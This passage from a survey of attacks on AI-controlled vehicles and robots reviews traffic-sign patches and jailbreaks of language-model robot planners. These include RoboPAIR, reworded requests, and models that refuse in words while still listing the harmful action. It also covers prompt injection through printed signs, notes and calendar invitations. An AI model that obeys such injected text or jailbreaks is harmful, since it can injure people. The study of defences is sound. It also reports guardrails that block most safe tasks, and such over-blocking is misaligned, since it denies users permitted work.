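Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such results carry over to other cars. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the detector. They designed each attack on two public detection models. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits (one could read both), so there were 30 combinations of attack, detection model, car and sign to test. The team drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking structure in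 bright sun.

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models.

Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that works one time in five would fail all three runs about half the time. The low speed also gave each camera far longer to detect the sign than it would have on a normal road, which probably made the sign harder to hide.

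### Why success per frame is not success per encounter

Earlier studies mostly counted the share of video frames in which an attack worked, but a car records many frames of each sign. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in any one frame with probability 0.9, the car records 30 frames, and the frames are independent. The chance that the car misses the sign in all 30 frames is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. For a 50% chance of hiding the sign in all 30, the attacker would need a success rate of about 97.7% per frame.

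The same arithmetic helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. A poster that the model mistakes for a stop sign in only 10% of frames would cause at least one false detection in 96% of encounters.

Real frames are not independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same view in almost the same light. A patch that works in one will usually work in the next. If all 30 frames succeeded or failed together, the sticker would hide the sign in 90% of encounters instead of 4%. The true figure for a given patch probably lies between the two and depends on how the patch's effect varies as the car approaches.

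Wang and colleagues measured this variation for a later attack by Eykholt's group, built for detectors, which have to find a sign as well as label it. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average of 56.8% is a poor guide to whether an approaching car would miss the sign, because the car gets a good view of it at close range.

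Tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next, can help either the attacker or the defender. Some trackers report an object only after several detections in a row. If the car in the example needed three consecutive detections, its chance of reporting the sign would fall from 96% to about 2.5%, still assuming independent frames. But trackers also typically keep tracking an object for up to 3 seconds after the camera loses it, so a short clear view can be enough to defeat a hiding attack.

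Some commercial cars remember signs for much longer. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. To estimate what this does to an attack, the team divided the approach into stretches just long enough for a car to memorise a sign:

- chance of hiding a real sign = *h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *hₘ*
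- chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *aₘ*)

where *hᵢ* and *aᵢ* are the success rates of the two attacks in stretch *i*. With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and shows a false one 97% of the time. For the attack by Eykholt's group, the estimated success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. The strongest hiding attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, while a false-sign attack from the same earlier paper reached 87.6%.

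Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. All six attacks that the team tried on the one car without it failed, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The estimate also counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour needs nearly 18 metres to brake, so if it first detected a stop sign at 12 metres, it would display the sign correctly and still drive past it.

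D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, found the opposite pattern with distance. They used an image generator to make patches that would look more like ordinary pictures than noise. They then parked a QCar, a small research vehicle, in front of a stop sign and recorded its detector's confidence for 15 seconds at a time, varying the distance, the patch size and the patch's position on the sign. At 30 centimetres, the largest patches lowered the confidence by 0.32 to 0.36 from a baseline of 0.78. At 90 centimetres, they lowered it by no more than 0.013.

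A moving car would first see the sign from further away and would probably detect it before the patch had much effect. The experiment can't confirm this, because neither the car nor the sign moved and the team measured the detector's confidence, not how often it missed the sign. The team has yet to run a closed-loop test, in which detections trigger braking.

D'Urso and colleagues also tested plain black and white squares. At 60 centimetres, a large black square reduced confidence more than any optimised patch of the same size. Some of the effect that researchers attribute to a patch's pattern may therefore come from covering part of the sign, and they can't separate the two effects without testing plain squares for comparison.

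### Attacks on complete driving systems

Most self-driving software processes the model's output further before using it to control the car. Wong and colleagues tested how much this matters by attacking three complete driving programs from a public competition (TCP, NEAT and Rails) in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The attacker knew the weights of the vision model but nothing about the rest of the program, and could place one fixed patch in the scene.

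Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer it failed at first, even though they changed the model's proposed path. TCP and NEAT compare that path with the next GPS target on the route, and steer towards the target if the two differ too much. When the team switched off these rules, the patch pushed TCP out of its lane. NEAT still stayed in its lane, probably because of how its controller converts a path into steering commands.

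The GPS rules alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. They work only if the car knows its true position, and the experiment assumed that the attacker could not change the GPS readings. An attacker who could spoof satellite navigation might remove this protection or even use it to steer the car. The rules also did not prevent unnecessary stops. Designers usually treat stopping as the safe choice, so they may have little reason to write rules that overrule it.

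Sun and colleagues got a very different result with a moving patch. A car with a screen on its rear drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. Using a rear camera to track the victim, it switches between patches for five steering directions to correct the victim's course as it drifts. In CARLA, this led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The result was the same for both driving programs they tested, one of which was a version of TCP.

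This attack may have succeeded where a fixed patch failed because the screen stays in view and the attacker can correct mistakes. But Sun and colleagues used a different version of TCP and don't discuss the GPS rules that protected it in the earlier study. They also report no runs with a blank screen, which would have shown how much of the effect came from having a car in front.

On one route, the attack failed to make the victim follow the attacker's full course in 3 of 14 combinations of weather and light, two with heavy rain and one with glare from a low sun. The team also tried the method indoors on a small physical car, using a phone as the screen. The car normally steered almost straight, but the patches turned its wheels by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left or 13.1 degrees to the right.

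Projected images can also steer small cars. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines onto a track in front of cars that steered with a single camera. The cars veered strongly while their software ran at its normal speed, so a monitor that checks for slow processing would not have detected the attack.

*Off the Rails* (2026) reports tests on newer planners that generate candidate paths and score them, as the campus delivery robot's planner does. Simulated patches had mixed effects. They mainly caused frontal collisions and never made the planners leave the road or drive the wrong way. Changing the digital image directly did far more damage but would require access to the car's software.

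### The dispute over real-world risk

The results depend heavily on how much of the vehicle the attack has to get through.

| Study | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Sign classifier with cropped images | Sign misread in 84.8% of frames from a moving car |
| Wang and colleagues | Sign readers in four commercial cars | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| D’Urso and colleagues | Detector on a small parked car | Confidence down by up to 0.36 at 30 cm, and hardly at all at 90 cm |
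| Wong and colleagues | Three complete driving programs in a simulator | All three stopped; steering attacks failed against GPS rules |
| Sun and colleagues | Two complete driving programs in a simulator | Victim diverted on 34 of 39 routes with each |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Small real cars with one camera | Large steering errors |

Researchers still publish many attacks that they have tested only on isolated models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, describes patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign, which makes them less noticeable. Its tests cover four recognition networks and printed signs at various distances and angles, but they do not include a vehicle.

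A vision error can grow as it passes through a robot or have no effect on its behaviour, depending on whether a later part of the robot has independent information to check the image against. A complete vehicle adds such checks. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a detector missed more than 70% of its targets, yet the full driving system behaved normally. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) argue in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* that errors can grow on their way to the motors because the output of robot vision feeds planning and control with little human oversight.

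The low average success rate on commercial cars understates the risk. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that other researchers had designed for other models, and even so, two of the 30 combinations worked every time. A real attacker needs only one patch that works on one type of car, and could rent that car and test patches in private until one works.

In many cars, the sign reader mainly informs a human driver, who can still see the sign. None of these experiments attacked a commercial robotaxi or delivery robot. Robots that steer from a single camera probably have the least protection, although many of them are slow. Researchers have also used patches to attack vision-language-action models (VLAs).

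### Defences, and attacks that adapt to them

One defence is to train a more robust model. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test on a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of its surface. Four networks each classified photographs taken from four distances. They were right in 12 of 16 cases with the defence and 6 of 16 without it. But the attackers had designed the bars using other models, so the test doesn't show how the defence would handle a patch made to beat it.

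Attacks designed to defeat a known defence are called adaptive. If a defence *D* cleans each image before the model sees it, the attacker replaces *f*(*x*) with *f*(*D*(*x*)) when optimising a new patch. NIST (2025) includes knowledge of the defences in its definition of a white-box attack. It also warns that most defences are supported by experiments, not mathematical guarantees, and that new attacks may defeat them.

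Sun and colleagues tested a filter that blurs the parts of an image that have unusually sharp detail. The filter reduced successful diversions from 13 of 14 routes to 9 of 14. This drop overstates the filter's value, because one of the five failed routes had also failed without the filter, and on the other four the victim had already driven 98–99% of the attacker's route. The attackers had not even redesigned their patches to counter the filter.

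Stronger cleaning may take too long. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues include real-time speed among their four criteria for judging defences. The blurring filter adds about 11 milliseconds per frame, but a method that cleans images with a generative model takes around 200. Driving software that handles 20 frames a second has only 50 milliseconds to process each one.

Within its assumptions, certified detection is guaranteed to work against every possible patch, including those designed to evade it. The software masks different parts of the image and compares the model's answers. If one mask hides the entire patch, the answer should return to normal, and the software raises an alarm because the answers disagree. Like most work on the method, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) mainly assumes a single square patch. Two bars across a sign would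 fall outside that assumption unless the assumed square was large enough to cover both.

Designers can also change how the vehicle uses its detections, though a change that makes one attack harder may make another easier. If the vehicle remembers signs for longer, a real sign is harder to hide, but a single false detection also lasts longer. Requiring several detections in a row makes a false sign harder to create but a real one easier to hide. A map of known signs would help against both attacks, at least for permanent signs and while the car knows its position. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading car brands that offer sign reading, and for 12 of them they found no evidence that the system uses anything besides the camera.

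### Classification in NIST and MITRE ATLAS

These attacks fit NIST's evasion class better than most false sensor signals do. NIST itself illustrates evasion with misleading road markings that could send a driverless car into oncoming traffic. Its taxonomy places evasion under integrity violations, in which an attacker makes a model produce outputs that serve the attacker's purpose. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) divides the same attack into steps:

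| What the attacker does | MITRE ATLAS technique | NIST equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a model similar to the target | Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Part of the attacker's knowledge |
| Designs the patch | Craft Adversarial Data | No separate entry |
| Places it where the camera will see it | Physical Environment Access | Control of testing data |
| Causes the wrong output | Evade AI Model | Evasion |

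"Testing data" here means whatever the model receives after training, so anyone who can put a sticker on a sign controls some of it.

Some cases are harder to classify. A patch that stops a car uses an evasion method, but the effect on the car's owner is a loss of availability. Projected lane lines may look real to people too, so a model that follows them has arguably read the image correctly. The same is true of a detector that reports a complete false car in lidar data. A plain black square over a stop sign causes a wrong output without any adversarial design, and calling it an attack on AI adds little to calling it vandalism. Printed commands that a robot reads and obeys belong under indirect prompt injection rather than evasion.

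## Harmful commands to robots run by language models

Many robots now accept spoken or typed requests, which a large language model turns into steps or code. An attacker who can talk to such a robot can tell it to do harm, without having to deceive its sensors. Most language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so the attacker may need a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safety training or rules forbid.

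### From harmful text to a harmful plan

A chatbot jailbreak succeeds once the model writes the forbidden text, but a robot jailbreak must also produce a plan the robot can carry out. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) explains why PAIR, an established method for jailbreaking chatbots, works poorly on robots. Its prompts often request information, such as a tutorial, when the attacker needs code. The code it obtains may not account for obstacles in the room or may call functions that the robot doesn't have.

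Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, therefore measure two rates:

- bypass rate = commands that get past the model's refusals ÷ all commands tried
- execution rate = commands that have the intended physical result ÷ commands that get past the refusals

Multiplying the bypass rate by the execution rate gives the share of all commands that cause the intended harm. When a small open model in a simulated home received plain harmful requests, the bypass rate was below 55% and the execution rate below 30% for every type of harm, so fewer than 17% of the requests had the intended result. Padding a harmful plan with irrelevant steps got more commands past the refusals, but fewer of those commands then worked.

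### The experiments of 2024

Robey and colleagues adapted PAIR into RoboPAIR. One language model writes a command, the robot's model answers, and another model scores how harmful the answer is. The first model uses the score to improve the command. RoboPAIR adds a description of the robot's functions and another model that scores whether the robot could run the resulting code. The process ends when both scores are high enough, or after ten rounds.

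The team attacked three systems, with a different level of access to each. Dolphins, Nvidia's language model for self-driving cars, is public, so the team had its weights. The Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle from Clearpath Robotics, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The team knew the planner's instructions but could not change the software that handled maps and motors. The Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree, took only voice commands and passed them to a closed OpenAI model.

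Each system was tested on seven harmful tasks, with five trials of each. The tasks for Dolphins involved driving, such as hitting pedestrians on a crossing. The other two systems had the same list of tasks, which included blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching people and colliding with someone.

| System | Plain request | Repeated with fewer details | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
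| Dolphins | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

RoboPAIR's perfect score counts the best of up to ten attempts. The result is stronger for the Go2, which had to carry out the action physically, than for Dolphins, which only had to write a driving plan. But the team had preparation that a passer-by would not have had. It first got the Go2 to reveal its hidden instructions, then used them to develop commands on OpenAI's models before trying those commands on the robot.

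A much cruder method worked almost as well. After a refusal, the team asked again for the same movements without mentioning the harmful purpose. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, argues that methods such as RoboPAIR need a lot of computing and considerable access to the model, but this one needs neither. Whether it counts as a jailbreak is debatable, because walking a metre and sitting down breaks no rule unless the robot is carrying a bomb, and only the earlier request mentioned a bomb.

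The Go2's language model could also call a function that switched off obstacle avoidance, and the team used it to make the robot collide with obstacles. Removing the model's access to that function would have blocked this attack, whatever anyone said to the robot.

*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) contains 277 harmful requests for robots, covering physical harm, privacy violations, fraud, sabotage and three other categories. With GPT-4 Turbo as the planner, plain requests produced harmful actions 25% of the time. Adding jailbreaks collected from the internet cut this to 14% or less, because the model would accept the jailbreak but stop responding as a robot, so it produced no actions.

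The team then tried three methods designed for robots. The first placed the request in a role-play that kept the model acting as a robot, and the second reworded the request to describe the movement without naming the harm. The third used a mismatch between the model's words and its actions. The planner returned a spoken reply and a list of actions separately, and it sometimes apologised in the reply while listing the forbidden action. The motor software acted on the list. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training covers ordinary language much better than code-like output.

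Across five models, the three methods succeeded 36% to 88% of the time, compared with 24% to 49% for plain requests. On real robot arms, the average success rate was 68.57%, compared with 22.85% for plain requests.

On one open model, checking the spoken reply against the actions reduced the success rate of the refuse-but-act method from 36% to 21%. The check hardly affected reworded requests, whose success rate fell from 60% to 58%, because the model's spoken reply had also agreed to them. Extra training on the physical effects of actions cut the success rate of reworded requests to 49%, but it made the role-play method slightly more successful.

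### Newer models

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard test for these attacks, with 18 categories of harm. The categories draw on the industrial robot safety standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and reports of accidents and injuries. A language model extracted candidate categories from the standards, and human experts merged and extended them. Six of the categories concern physical damage, such as collisions and crushing, and four concern recordings and personal data. The other eight are discrimination, deception, public disruption, pornography, hateful conduct, weapons, theft and trespassing.

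The test has 590 images, each paired with one harmful and one harmless instruction that a robot in that scene could carry out. Without a jailbreak, five models refused between 88% and 98% of the harmful instructions and accepted at least 95% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the most, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the only one built for robots, refused the fewest.

These figures look much better than those of 2024, though the test was probably easier than real use. The team asked each model to answer "okay" or "deny" depending on whether the request was malicious, which told the model what to look for. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models tested, had also written most of the requests, and the team had told it to leave no doubt about which were malicious.

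Yeke and colleagues ran jailbreaks only on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. They also tested two defences: a reminder to the model that the scene is real, and RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan against safety rules. The table pools their results for all 590 images.

| | No defence | Reminder | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request (BadRobot) succeeds | 75% | 72% | 75% |
| RoboPAIR succeeds | 56% | 53% | 36% |
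| Role-play (BadRobot) succeeds | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| Refuse-but-act (BadRobot) succeeds | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| Harmless instruction accepted | 94% | 98% | 100% |

Neither defence appears to make the robot worse at ordinary tasks, but the last row of the table is weak evidence for this. The undefended model accepted 98% of the same harmless instructions in the earlier test, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. RoboGuard can only block plans, so it shouldn't make a robot accept more requests. Its 100% probably reflects the difficulty of scoring a plan checker in a test where the model gives one-word answers.

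The attack results are also limited because the models could answer only "okay" or "deny". They produced no separate list of actions, so we can't tell from the 9% figure whether newer models still refuse in words and act anyway. Nobody checked whether the reworded instructions would still have caused harm.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for harm in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* by running the resulting plans in a simulated home. With GPT-4o as the planner, five attacks caused the intended harm in 48% of cases on average. Reworded requests did so least often, at 32%, and role-play most often, at 55%. Reworded requests were also the least successful with DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer open model, where the five attacks averaged 42%. Rewording may make a model more likely to accept a request but also make the resulting plan less likely to cause the intended harm.

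The GPT-4o planner completed only 65% of harmless tasks, so some attacks probably failed because the robot was not very capable. A more capable planner could do more damage if it were no better at refusing harmful commands. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither study tested Gemini Robotics ER 2, the successor to the model in RoboJailBench. There is evidence that models have become better at refusing plain requests, but little evidence of how often a jailbreak of a current robot model would cause physical harm.

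### Harmless words with dangerous results

Chatbot safety training mostly teaches a model to recognise harmful language. The command "Put the metal fork in the microwave" contains none, and recognising its danger requires knowing what microwaves do to metal.

A separate team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill*, looked for this difference inside language models. They trained one simple classifier to separate safe instructions from those with harmful wording, and another to separate safe instructions from physically dangerous ones. Each classifier calculates

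*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *p* is the estimated probability of danger, *h* is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for the instruction, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. If both dangers looked the same inside the model, the two sets of weights would point in similar directions.

In a small model, the angle between them was 76 degrees. Some angle would appear by chance, so the team also split the dangerous instructions at random and repeated the calculation. The angles from the random splits averaged 60 degrees and never reached 76. Physical danger therefore seems to be a partly separate signal, which would help explain why training on harmful text carries over poorly.

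Asking a model directly whether a task is dangerous produces many false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, caught 95.7% of the physically dangerous tasks but rejected 37% of the safe ones. In a harder test, the danger came from an object and a place combined, so no single word revealed it. Models of several sizes from the same family scored 54% to 58%, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used a model's internal activations scored 67%. Newer models may do better on this test because it depends on knowledge they can learn.

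However much general knowledge a model has, it needs facts about the scene to judge whether a command is harmful. Robey and colleagues point out that walking forward is harmless in an empty room but harmful if a person is in the way. A planner that receives only the words "walk forward" can't detect whether anyone is in the way, so either the robot's sensors must supply that information or another part of the robot must check the movement.

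In the simulated-home study, two safety filters were worse at stopping attacks when they also received the robot's camera image. With Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model trained to classify unsafe content, 20% of attacks caused harm when the filter was given only the request, and 29% did when it was also given the image. The researchers suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects outweighed the suspicious wording. The image did reduce false alarms.

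### What it costs to block attacks

A guardrail, such as Llama Guard, is a separate program that checks requests, plans or actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The guardrail study measured the harm that still occurred and the share of safe requests each guardrail blocked.

| Guardrail | Harm, GPT-4o | Safe requests blocked, GPT-4o | Harm, DeepSeek | Safe requests blocked, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
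| None | 48% | – | 42% | – |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules for each action) | 36% | 3% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama Guard (reads the request) | 20% | 3% | 18% | 3% |
| EMBGuard (reads the plan) | 20% | 31% | 18% | 27% |
| RoboSafe (language model checks each action) | 6% | 91% | 15% | 75% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but with GPT-4o the robot completed only 11% of safe tasks and took more than four times as long. With DeepSeek, RoboSafe prevented only slightly more harm than Llama Guard and blocked far more safe requests.

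False alarms matter a lot because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. At the GPT-4o rates, RoboSafe would block about 909 of the 999 harmless requests, and Llama Guard about 27. The chance that the attack causes harm would fall from 48% to 6% with RoboSafe and to 20% with Llama Guard. A household would probably switch RoboSafe off. Operators of a robot that handles dangerous chemicals might accept more false alarms than a household would, but probably not that many.

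### Authorised users and intruders

Safety training teaches a model to judge what a command asks for, which may not show who sent it. A model trained this way could refuse an owner's order to spy on a guest, even though the owner has a valid login. It could not stop an intruder who has taken over the owner's account from sending a delivery robot to the wrong room, because the same command would be acceptable from the owner.

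Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, therefore separate safety from permission. The user approves a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times, and signs it with a cryptographic key. In simplified form, the robot may carry out an action *a* only if

*S*(*s*, *a*) = 1 and *a* ∈ Π(*s*, *t*)

where *S* is the safety check, *s* is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and Π is the set of actions that the signed mission permits in that state at time *t*. The language model can propose an action but can't add it to the mission.

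In a preliminary test, attackers inserted instructions that changed the mission, and two language models followed them in 109 of 240 trials. The permission check rejected all 109 resulting actions. It would not stop an owner, or an intruder with a stolen signing key, from signing a harmful mission, so the safety check would have to catch those cases.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), which lists threats to robots run by language models, similarly separates attackers who impersonate part of the system from planners that send unsafe plans to the robot unchecked. An intruder who can send commands straight to the motor software doesn't need to jailbreak the language model.

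This distinction does not apply in many experiments. Huang and colleagues, for example, assume a robot in a factory, shopping centre or other public place that takes commands from anyone. Everyone who speaks to such a robot is effectively an authorised user, so its owner must either restrict who can command it or limit what it can do for strangers.

### Classification in NIST and MITRE ATLAS

NIST classifies jailbreaks mainly by the attacker's purpose. In a presentation on NIST's taxonomy, its lead author, Apostol Vassilev, lists misuse as a goal, along with availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises. Misuse means deliberately getting around the technical restrictions a generative AI system's owner has placed on its use. In a blog post about the taxonomy, Cisco gives direct prompting as one way attackers do this.

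MITRE ATLAS classifies the same attack by method. *Direct*, a form of prompt injection, covers prompts that an attacker enters as a user of the model. *LLM Jailbreak* covers getting the model to ignore its safety behaviour, for example so that it uses tools or performs actions. Calling a robot's movement functions fits that description reasonably well.

| Case | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
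| A user gets the model past a refusal | Misuse, by direct prompting | Direct prompt injection; LLM Jailbreak |
| The model refuses in words but issues the action | Misuse, by direct prompting | Direct prompt injection; LLM Jailbreak |
| A harmless-sounding command has a harmful result | Misuse if it gets around a restriction | Direct prompt injection; LLM Jailbreak only if it gets around a safeguard |
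| An intruder sends ordinary commands from a stolen account | No clear class | Account theft comes first; no jailbreak |

Harmless-sounding commands are the hardest to classify. If nobody has told the robot to keep metal out of the microwave, a user who asks it to put metal in has not bypassed any restriction. The model is following an ordinary instruction, even though doing so could start a fire.

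## Instructions hidden in what a robot sees or reads

An attacker can also give a robot orders by writing them where the robot will read them, such as on a road sign, on a parcel label or in a calendar entry. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in material that a model reads while doing someone else's task. The attacker doesn't need an account or access to the robot's app.

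### How a sign becomes an instruction

A vision-language model converts all its inputs into lists of numbers before it combines them. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the process as

*y* = *fₗ*( *fᵥ*(*I*), *fₜ*(*p*) )

- *p* is the operator's written request, and *fₜ* converts it to numbers
- *I* is the camera image, and *fᵥ* converts it to numbers of the same kind
- *fₗ* is the language model that combines the two and produces the output *y*, such as "stop"

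This formula does not record who wrote which words. The word "stop" on a sign and the word "stop" in the request reach the language model in the same form, and the model has to infer from context which one to act on. Documents and tool results are even harder to separate from the request, because they usually enter the model as text alongside it.

Unlike a patch, an injected instruction works only if the model reads it correctly, so models that read text better may be easier to attack this way. Burbano and colleagues also tried to make a drone choose the wrong roof with an ordinary patch, designed with full knowledge of a small open model. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, enough to hide most of the roof. A patch covering 64% of the image succeeded 40% of the time, but nobody could install one that size unnoticed.

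### How CHAI designs a sign

CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI) is a method for finding signs that a robot's model will follow. The attacker can't see the model's weights but can query it, and knows the written instructions that the robot's maker gave it. The search is for the sign that works on the most images:

choose *π* to maximise Σᵢ 1[ *f*( *p*, *Iᵢ* ⊕ *π* ) = *tᵢ* ]

Here *π* is the sign's wording and appearance, ⊕ means placing the sign in image *Iᵢ*, and *tᵢ* is the output the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives that output and 0 otherwise.

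In the first stage of the search, a language model proposes short phrases, the software tries each one on the target, and the results guide the next proposals. This produces a list of about ten phrases. In the second stage, the software tests random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the best, and samples more combinations like them.

As with patches, a sign designed for a single view transfers poorly to others. Designing a separate sign for each landing image raised the attack's success rate on those images from 73% to 84%, but the same signs worked only 48% of the time on new images.

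### What the signs did

The team tested three tasks on GPT-4o and on InternVL 2.5, a small open model. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the sign was on the crowded one. In the second, a driving program called DriveLM chose an action based on photographs of real streets. In the third, a drone program called CloudTrack looked for a police car, and the attacker put a sign on an ordinary car.

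The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen output.

| Task and model | New images, no sign | Images used to design the sign | New images, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
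| Tracking, InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The attack results are strong for GPT-4o but weaker than they look for InternVL, which often made the attacker's choice even without a sign. In the driving test, the sign made that choice only 18 percentage points more common, and the results varied by about 15 points either way. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to attack on new images because it reads text better.

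UC Santa Cruz announced the work in *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, which gives a peak success rate of 95.5% for tracking. The paper's introduction gives the same figure, but no rate in its results tables is above 92.5%.

An earlier method, SceneTAP, asks a model to choose the text and its position in a single attempt. Against GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded 6% of the time for landing, 56% for driving and 77% for tracking on the images it had designed its text for. CHAI succeeded about ten times as often for landing, but its advantage was much smaller for the other two tasks.

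Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing test on GPT-4o, a poor phrase with optimised colours worked 6% of the time, and good phrases in plain colours worked 26% of the time. Optimising both raised the success rate to 73%. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the researchers, told the university that they don't yet understand why the model is so sensitive to such details.

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also made the driving program turn left towards pedestrians. An attacker might use another language so that people nearby can't read the sign. The team presents these as single examples, without success rates by language, so they don't show whether such signs work as well as English ones.

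For a physical test, the team put a small robotic car behind another vehicle, where it would normally stop, and printed signs with instructions to proceed. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a sign on the vehicle ahead and 93% with one beside it. The figures for InternVL were 17%, 54% and 42%. Both sets of figures come from photographs taken by the car's camera in varied light and positions, so they appear to count commands rather than collisions. One GPT-4o response included a warning that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

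The landing attack also worked in a closed-loop test in a flight simulator, where a sign sent the drone to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign.

### Later studies disagree about how often signs work

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested plain printed notes with no optimisation in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and one of 20 notes. They then asked three models to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket, but the arm did not carry out the plans. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model.

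These averages combine notes that nearly always worked with notes that never did. Generic labels, such as one naming a default basket, failed every time. Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the real operator had worded the command.

When the operator gave a more detailed command that spelled out the full sorting rule, the overall success rate of attacks on Gemini rose from 21% to 41%. Notes that proposed a different rule had never worked against the shorter commands, but they succeeded 38% of the time against the detailed one, perhaps because there was now a rule to replace.

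In almost every successful attack, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Qwen overlooked most notes, but it also seems to have been better than GPT-4o and Gemini at rejecting those it noticed. In trials where the explanation mentioned the note, Qwen followed it about 21% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 58% for Gemini. These counts, from Samarakoon and colleagues, seem inconsistent with their conclusion that Qwen resisted mainly because it paid less attention to text, and that it complied whenever it mentioned a note.

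In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that models obeyed much less often. They gave seven models a user's instruction and an image with a line of conflicting text in one corner. Most models could transcribe the text when asked, but often ignored it when planning. In one set of tests, GPT-4o followed 8% of misleading texts and GPT-5 followed none. The study covered both image editing and robot tasks, and robot tasks were more vulnerable.

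Chang and colleagues argue that CHAI's task was easier to attack because a drone deciding which roof is safe has no instruction for the sign to contradict, so the sign only has to supply an answer. That probably explains part of the gap, but the fruit-sorting commands named a basket and the notes still often overrode them. Wording probably explains some of the rest. When Chang and colleagues added a false claim that the original task was finished and an order to ignore earlier instructions, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o in image editing rose from 8% to 29%. When they also added warnings and icons, it fell to 5%.

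The newest models in these three studies date from 2025, so the studies don't show how often a sign would mislead a robot running a current model.

### Calendar invitations and tool results

The text can also arrive through software. In August 2025, researchers at the security company SafeBreach demonstrated an attack on Google's Gemini assistant, which they describe in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). MITRE lists it in ATLAS as case AML.CS0063, and the attack has four steps:

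1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini adds the title to the conversation.
3. The instructions tell Gemini to wait, which avoids restrictions that apply while it is handling the retrieved title.
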